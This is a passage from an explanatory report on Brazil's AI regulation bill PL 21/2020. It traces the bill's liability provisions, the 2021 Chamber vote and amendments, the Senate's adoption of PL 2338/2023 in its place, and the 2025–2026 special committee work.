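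The commission's draft in the Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) has a liability chapter, which requires suppliers and operators to repair in full any harm their AI systems cause, however autonomous the systems are. Liability is strict for high-risk systems and for those the draft bans as excessively risky. For all other systems, the draft presumes that the supplier or operator is at fault unless it proves otherwise. A supplier or operator can escape liability by proving that it didn't release, use or profit from the system, or that the harm came entirely from the victim, a third party or an outside event beyond its control. Consumers keep the protection of the Consumer Code.

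This would have helped the bystander considerably. If the loader counted as high-risk, she wouldn't need to prove negligence. Otherwise, the companies would have to prove they had been careful. But the draft makes suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable only "to the extent of their participation" in the harm. That wording resembles the limit in Canziani's paragraph 3 and is hard to reconcile with the duty to repair the harm in full. On a strict reading, the bystander could still claim only R$30,000 from the operator.

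The Senate abandoned this structure in its 2024 text. Gomes's committee version applies the Consumer Code to consumer cases and the Civil Code to most others, while leaving special liability laws in force. Where the Civil Code applies, the liability rule depends on the system's autonomy and risk, the nature of the agents, and any liability rules that already apply to them. These criteria resemble those in Bohn Gass's rejected amendment.

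Polla, who examined the text the Senate approved, welcomed its return to existing law, which has years of experience behind it. But he found the Senate's text less predictable than the jurists' draft, under which a company would know from its system's risk class whether liability was strict. Under the Senate's text, a court would have to decide this case by case.

Gomes's version requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof when the victim is in a weak position to prove her case, or when the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. The reversal covers all the requirements of liability, so it could extend to causation, whereas the jurists' draft reversed the burden only on fault and only for systems that weren't high-risk. The bystander still wouldn't know in advance whether she had to prove negligence. But if the loader's software was too opaque for her to investigate,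 the companies would have to show that they had not been negligent, or that the software had not caused her injury.

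## What happened in the vote of 29 September 2021, and what became of the text?

Deputies approved Canziani's text by a wide margin on 29 September 2021, and only one party reportedly opposed it. The Senate never voted on it. Senators worked on a different text and archived PL 21/2020 on 10 December 2024, the day they passed PL 2338/2023.

### Two attempts to delay the vote

The session began with a request to take the bill off the agenda. Six parties advised their members how to vote on it: Podemos, Novo, Cidadania, the Liberal Party (PL), the Greens (PV) and the Workers' Party (PT). The Chamber's official summary lists speakers and subjects but not results, but the request must have failed, because Canziani then presented her opinion on the bill. No committee had voted on the bill, so her opinion from the floor was the only one the Chamber had.

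The PT next asked the Chamber to postpone the debate by one session. Leo de Brito, a PT deputy from Acre, spoke for the motion and said the text needed adjustments. The debate began after seven other parties gave their advice, so this motion apparently failed too.

In a short debate, six deputies spoke about the bill, including de Brito and Canziani, and a seventh used his turn to oppose a reform of the civil service. Congresso em Foco reported that Canziani argued that failing to pass the bill that day would inhibit investment in technology. Her argument supported having a law, but it did little to justify refusing a delay of one session, since the Senate still had to consider the text.

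De Brito then withdrew the PT's obstruction motions. Brazilian parties obstruct a vote by filing procedural requests, each of which takes up time with speeches and a separate vote. Congresso em Foco reports that he cancelled the PT's request for a postponement and committed the party to vote yes. But the official order of speakers shows that the parties had already advised their members on the one-session postponement before the debate, so he was probably withdrawing whatever motions the PT had left.

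Neither account explains why the PT changed course. It may have won changes to the text, or seen that it would lose. A few minutes later, Bismarck, speaking for the Democratic Labour Party (PDT), thanked de Brito for the withdrawal and asked deputies to approve the bill. The PT still had objections and kept two requests for separate votes on amendments.

### The vote on the main text

The Chamber then voted on the global substitute subamendment, Canziani's revised version of the whole text, and left the PT's two amendments for later. Twelve parties advised their members how to vote.

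The PT voted in favour. So did the Brazilian Democratic Movement (MDB), whose speaker, Valtenir Pereira, said that AI was helping science, farming and economic development around the world and that Brazil couldn't fall behind. Angela Amin of the Progressives (PP) also said it was important to pass the bill. The Brazilian Socialist Party (PSB) and Rede, both on the left or centre-left, gave advice on the vote too. The summary doesn't include that advice, but Congresso em Foco reported that only the Socialism and Liberty Party (PSOL) voted against.

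Talíria Petrone announced the position of her party, PSOL, which according to Congresso em Foco thought that the Chamber had not discussed the bill enough or held enough public hearings. PSOL's reported objection was therefore mainly to the process, and the timing of the substitute supports it. In a manifesto urging deputies to approve the substitute, the software industry association ABES (2021) described it as "presented on 28 September 2021", the day before the vote. Earlier drafts may have circulated, but people had only about a day to comment on that version.

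The only tally comes from the law firm TozziniFreire, which reported 413 votes in favour and 15 against. If the tally is right, 428 of the 513 deputies voted yes or no, and about 96 per cent of those who did supported the bill. The firm gives the figure for the bill as a whole and doesn't say which motion the deputies voted on.

The tally most likely belongs to the vote on the subamendment, because the Chamber rejected the procedural motions and both amendments, and the tally shows a large majority in favour. Only the Chamber's roll call could confirm this, since the PT had stopped obstructing and the Chamber might have approved the text by symbolic vote, with no recorded tally. The roll call would also show whether all 15 opponents came from PSOL. Even if PSOL was "the only party against", a few opponents could have come from other parties, because a party's advice doesn't normally bind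 its members.

Canziani and Bismarck thanked the party leaders after the vote. Bismarck also thanked a federal judge, Caroline Tauk.

### The PT's two amendments

The PT's separate votes concerned Floor Amendments 2 and 3. De Brito argued for both, and the Chamber rejected both.

One proposal would have required an impact study, with a public report, before anyone developed a high-risk AI system. The other called for ways for users to participate effectively, so that AI programs did not discriminate against social groups. Congresso em Foco, the source of these descriptions, calls the first proposal "Destaque nº4", or separate vote no. 4, but the official summary has no amendment with that number. This is probably because the Chamber numbers requests for separate votes independently of amendments, so the fourth request could concern the second amendment.

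Amendment 2 was probably the one on the impact study, and Amendment 3 the one on user participation. This assumes that the press account follows the order of voting, since the official summary doesn't describe what either amendment contained. There is also no tally for either vote.

The law firm TozziniFreire agrees about the impact study but says the other amendment required public authorities to take diversity measures. Both descriptions could be accurate if the amendment had several parts. Congresso em Foco was reporting on the session itself, and the law firm published its note a week later, so the press account is perhaps more reliable on the floor debate.

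The PT's proposed impact study would have changed the bill more. Unlike the impact reports in Bismarck's bill, it wouldn't have depended on an official asking for it. But the amendment needed a workable definition of high risk, which Canziani's text lacked. It also covered the development stage, before a product existed, and one of the industry federations at the July hearing had asked Congress to leave research and development alone. The Senate's later bill avoided this difficulty by requiring the assessment before a company released a high-risk system.

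The participation amendment addressed a narrower gap, the lack of any say for users in how a particular system works. In the text approved by the Câmara dos Deputados, Article 6 lets interested people comment on proposed rules through a public consultation, and Article 7 encourages governance that includes civil society, but neither gives users that say. For example, a welfare claimant could have commented on a draft regulation about automated benefit decisions, but not on the program that assessed her own claim.

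Bohn Gass's amendment on liability doesn't appear among the separate votes. It presumably fell with the other amendments Canziani had not accepted when the Chamber approved her subamendment.

### Did the liability exceptions arrive late?

Canziani's text existed in at least three versions: the substitute of 28 September, the subamendment that deputies voted on, and the final wording dated 30 September. Copies of the first two could not be found, so the versions cannot be compared directly. This matters most for paragraphs 3 and 4 of Article 6, which made exceptions to fault-based liability in cases involving consumers and people harmed by public services. It is unclear whether Canziani included them from the start or added them under pressure on the day of the vote.

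After a vote, the Chamber prepares a final wording that incorporates any successful amendments and corrects the drafting. Both of the PT's amendments failed, so the approved text probably matches the subamendment in substance. Any real change would have come earlier, between the substitute and the subamendment.

The text probably did change on the floor, since the subamendment suggests that Canziani accepted at least part of a floor amendment. The official summary doesn't show when she did so. It lists the rapporteur's opinion on five floor amendments to a cooking-gas subsidy, which the Chamber debated later in the same session, but not Canziani's opinion on the amendments to PL 21/2020. The PT asked for adjustments and then decided to stop obstructing, which would fit such a concession.

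Two further clues, both weak, support late addition. The first is in the drafting. Paragraphs 1 and 2 of Article 6 each begin by naming the item they expand, which is on risk management. Paragraphs 3 and 4 deal with liability but don't mention item VI, which contains the fault-based default. Someone may have written them separately, but a drafter might also have thought the connection obvious.

The other clue is TozziniFreire's note, which describes the fault-based default in some detail but doesn't mention the exception for consumers. A law firm's clients would want to know about that exception. The note's definition of AI also includes systems that operate "independently of human action", a phrase that isn't in the approved text, and leaves out "decisions", which is. The firm may have worked from an earlier draft without the exceptions, or it may equally have paraphrased loosely and left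 them out to save space.

A late addition is therefore plausible, but there is too little evidence to treat it as fact. The ABES manifesto doesn't help settle the question, because it praises the substitute in general terms, for its principles and its closeness to the OECD's recommendations.

With the vote, the Chamber also detached two of the bills grouped with PL 21/2020, PLs 240/20 and 4.120/20, so that they could proceed separately, according to TozziniFreire.

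### Three years in the Senate

The bill moved more slowly in the Senate. In November 2021, Senator Rodrigo Cunha asked for the Senate's science and technology committee to examine it. Three days later, a cross-party group of legislators who promote entrepreneurship wrote to the Senate's leadership, asking it to advance and approve the bill. The Senado Federal's official chronology, *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*, shows that neither request had much effect. The Senate published the bill on 3 February 2022 and joined it to two bills by senators, PL 5.051/2019 and PL 872/2021. The leadership did not act on Cunha's request until August 2023, when it declared the request moot.

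The commission of jurists took over the drafting in 2022. According to the Senado Federal report, its mandate covered all three bills, so Canziani's text was by then only one of the starting points. The Senate attached the commission's report to PL 21/2020 on 8 December 2022. The commission's report filled more than 900 pages of the official gazette.

In February 2023, the industry association ABES and another organisation wrote to the Senate asking it not to vote on the jurists' proposal before a broad public consultation. In 2021, critics of Canziani's bill had asked for more consultation, while ABES had backed her substitute when its dated version was at most a day old. The jurists' draft would have imposed much heavier duties on ABES's members, which gave them more to discuss but also gave ABES a reason to want delay.

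Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced a new bill based on the jurists' work, PL 2338/2023. On 16 August 2023, the Senate joined it to PL 21/2020 and four other bills and sent them all to a temporary committee on AI. Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, presented his first report in June 2024, six months before the Senate's vote. It recommended passing PL 2338/2023 and declaring PL 21/2020 superseded, and his later versions kept that recommendation.

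The committee continued to hear from people affected by the bill, including the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat, who appeared at a July 2024 hearing with representatives of Google and the banking federation. A September hearing dealt entirely with self-regulation and good practices, which Canziani's text had relied on. Speakers included the National Confederation of Industry and a technology trade group from Washington. Brasil de Fato reported that senators proposed almost 200 amendments before the committee approved the text by symbolic vote, after an agreement between the parties. By contrast, no committee had voted on PL 21/2020 before its final vote in the Chamber.

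However, both houses used urgency at the end. The Senate approved urgency for PL 2338/2023 on 5 December 2024, the day of the committee vote, and passed the bill five days later. As a result, it declared PL 21/2020 and six other bills *prejudicados*, or superseded, and sent them to the archive. This ruling means another decision has already settled a bill's subject, so it isn't a vote against the bill. The Senado Federal chronology shows the file reaching the archive at 9.50 that night.

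The choice of bill also affected which house would make the final decision. In Brazil, a bill that the second house changes goes back to the house where it began. If senators had rewritten PL 21/2020, the Chamber could have accepted or rejected their changes. Because they passed a bill of their own, the Senate will decide on any changes the Chamber makes.

### Canziani returns to the subject

Hugo Motta, the Speaker of the Chamber, created a special committee on PL 2338/2023 in May 2025. Two weeks before its first meeting, planned for 20 May, Congresso em Foco (2025) reported that Canziani would chair it. Motta chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a PP deputy from Paraíba who had been rapporteur for Brazil's tax reform, to write the committee's report. As chair, Canziani would lead the hearings and political negotiations, but Ribeiro would draft the text. A special committee normally has about 40 sessions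 of the full house to finish, though the Chamber can extend the deadline.

Canziani discussed her 2021 text in an interview that Congresso em Foco (2025) published on 7 May. The Chamber had passed the text and the Senate had set it aside, although the interviewer suggested that the Chamber had ignored it. Canziani said it consisted largely of principles because she had written it at "a moment of transition", before ChatGPT made generative AI a public issue. She thought the new law could still use some of its ideas, such as digital literacy. The text approved by the Chamber doesn't use that term, but Article 7 encourages training for workers and new teaching methods that prepare teachers to use AI in class.

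Canziani called the Senate's bill much more mature but wanted to change how it managed risk and dealt with copyright. Her main concern was the cost of compliance for small and medium-sized developers, some of whom might be unable to meet such complex obligations. She also planned to organise the committee's discussions by sector, covering farming, health, industry, and commerce and services. This resembles the sectoral regulation in her 2021 text, although a debate organised by sector need not produce a law that regulates by sector. She ruled out using the bill to regulate digital platforms.

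Her position on copyright is less consistent with her earlier text. The Senate's bill requires developers to pay the owners of protected works they use for training. Canziani questioned whether a law on AI should deal with copyright at all, but her own text had favoured developers by declaring that training on protected works was generally not an infringement. Leaving copyright out would remove the payment requirement without giving developers that protection, so courts would have to decide under existing law whether developers needed permission.

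Her position on liability had also changed. Under her 2021 text, authorities were to base any new liability rules on fault. In 2025, she said that Brazil didn't necessarily need new liability legislation, because the Civil Code, the Consumer Code and other laws already covered many of the questions. That position was close to the Senate's bill, which relies mainly on those two codes.

The special committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). These answered, for this bill, the complaint PSOL had made about the previous one. On 9 June 2026, Motta postponed the floor vote and said that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Ribeiro had not finished his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*.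 An agreement with the Senate first would make sense for the Chamber, since senators could otherwise reject its changes.

Ribeiro was still the rapporteur on 25 August 2026, during the national election campaign, and was still promoting the bill as a priority, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). This latest report on the bill's progress gives no sign of a vote, more than 20 months after the Senate approved PL 2338/2023.
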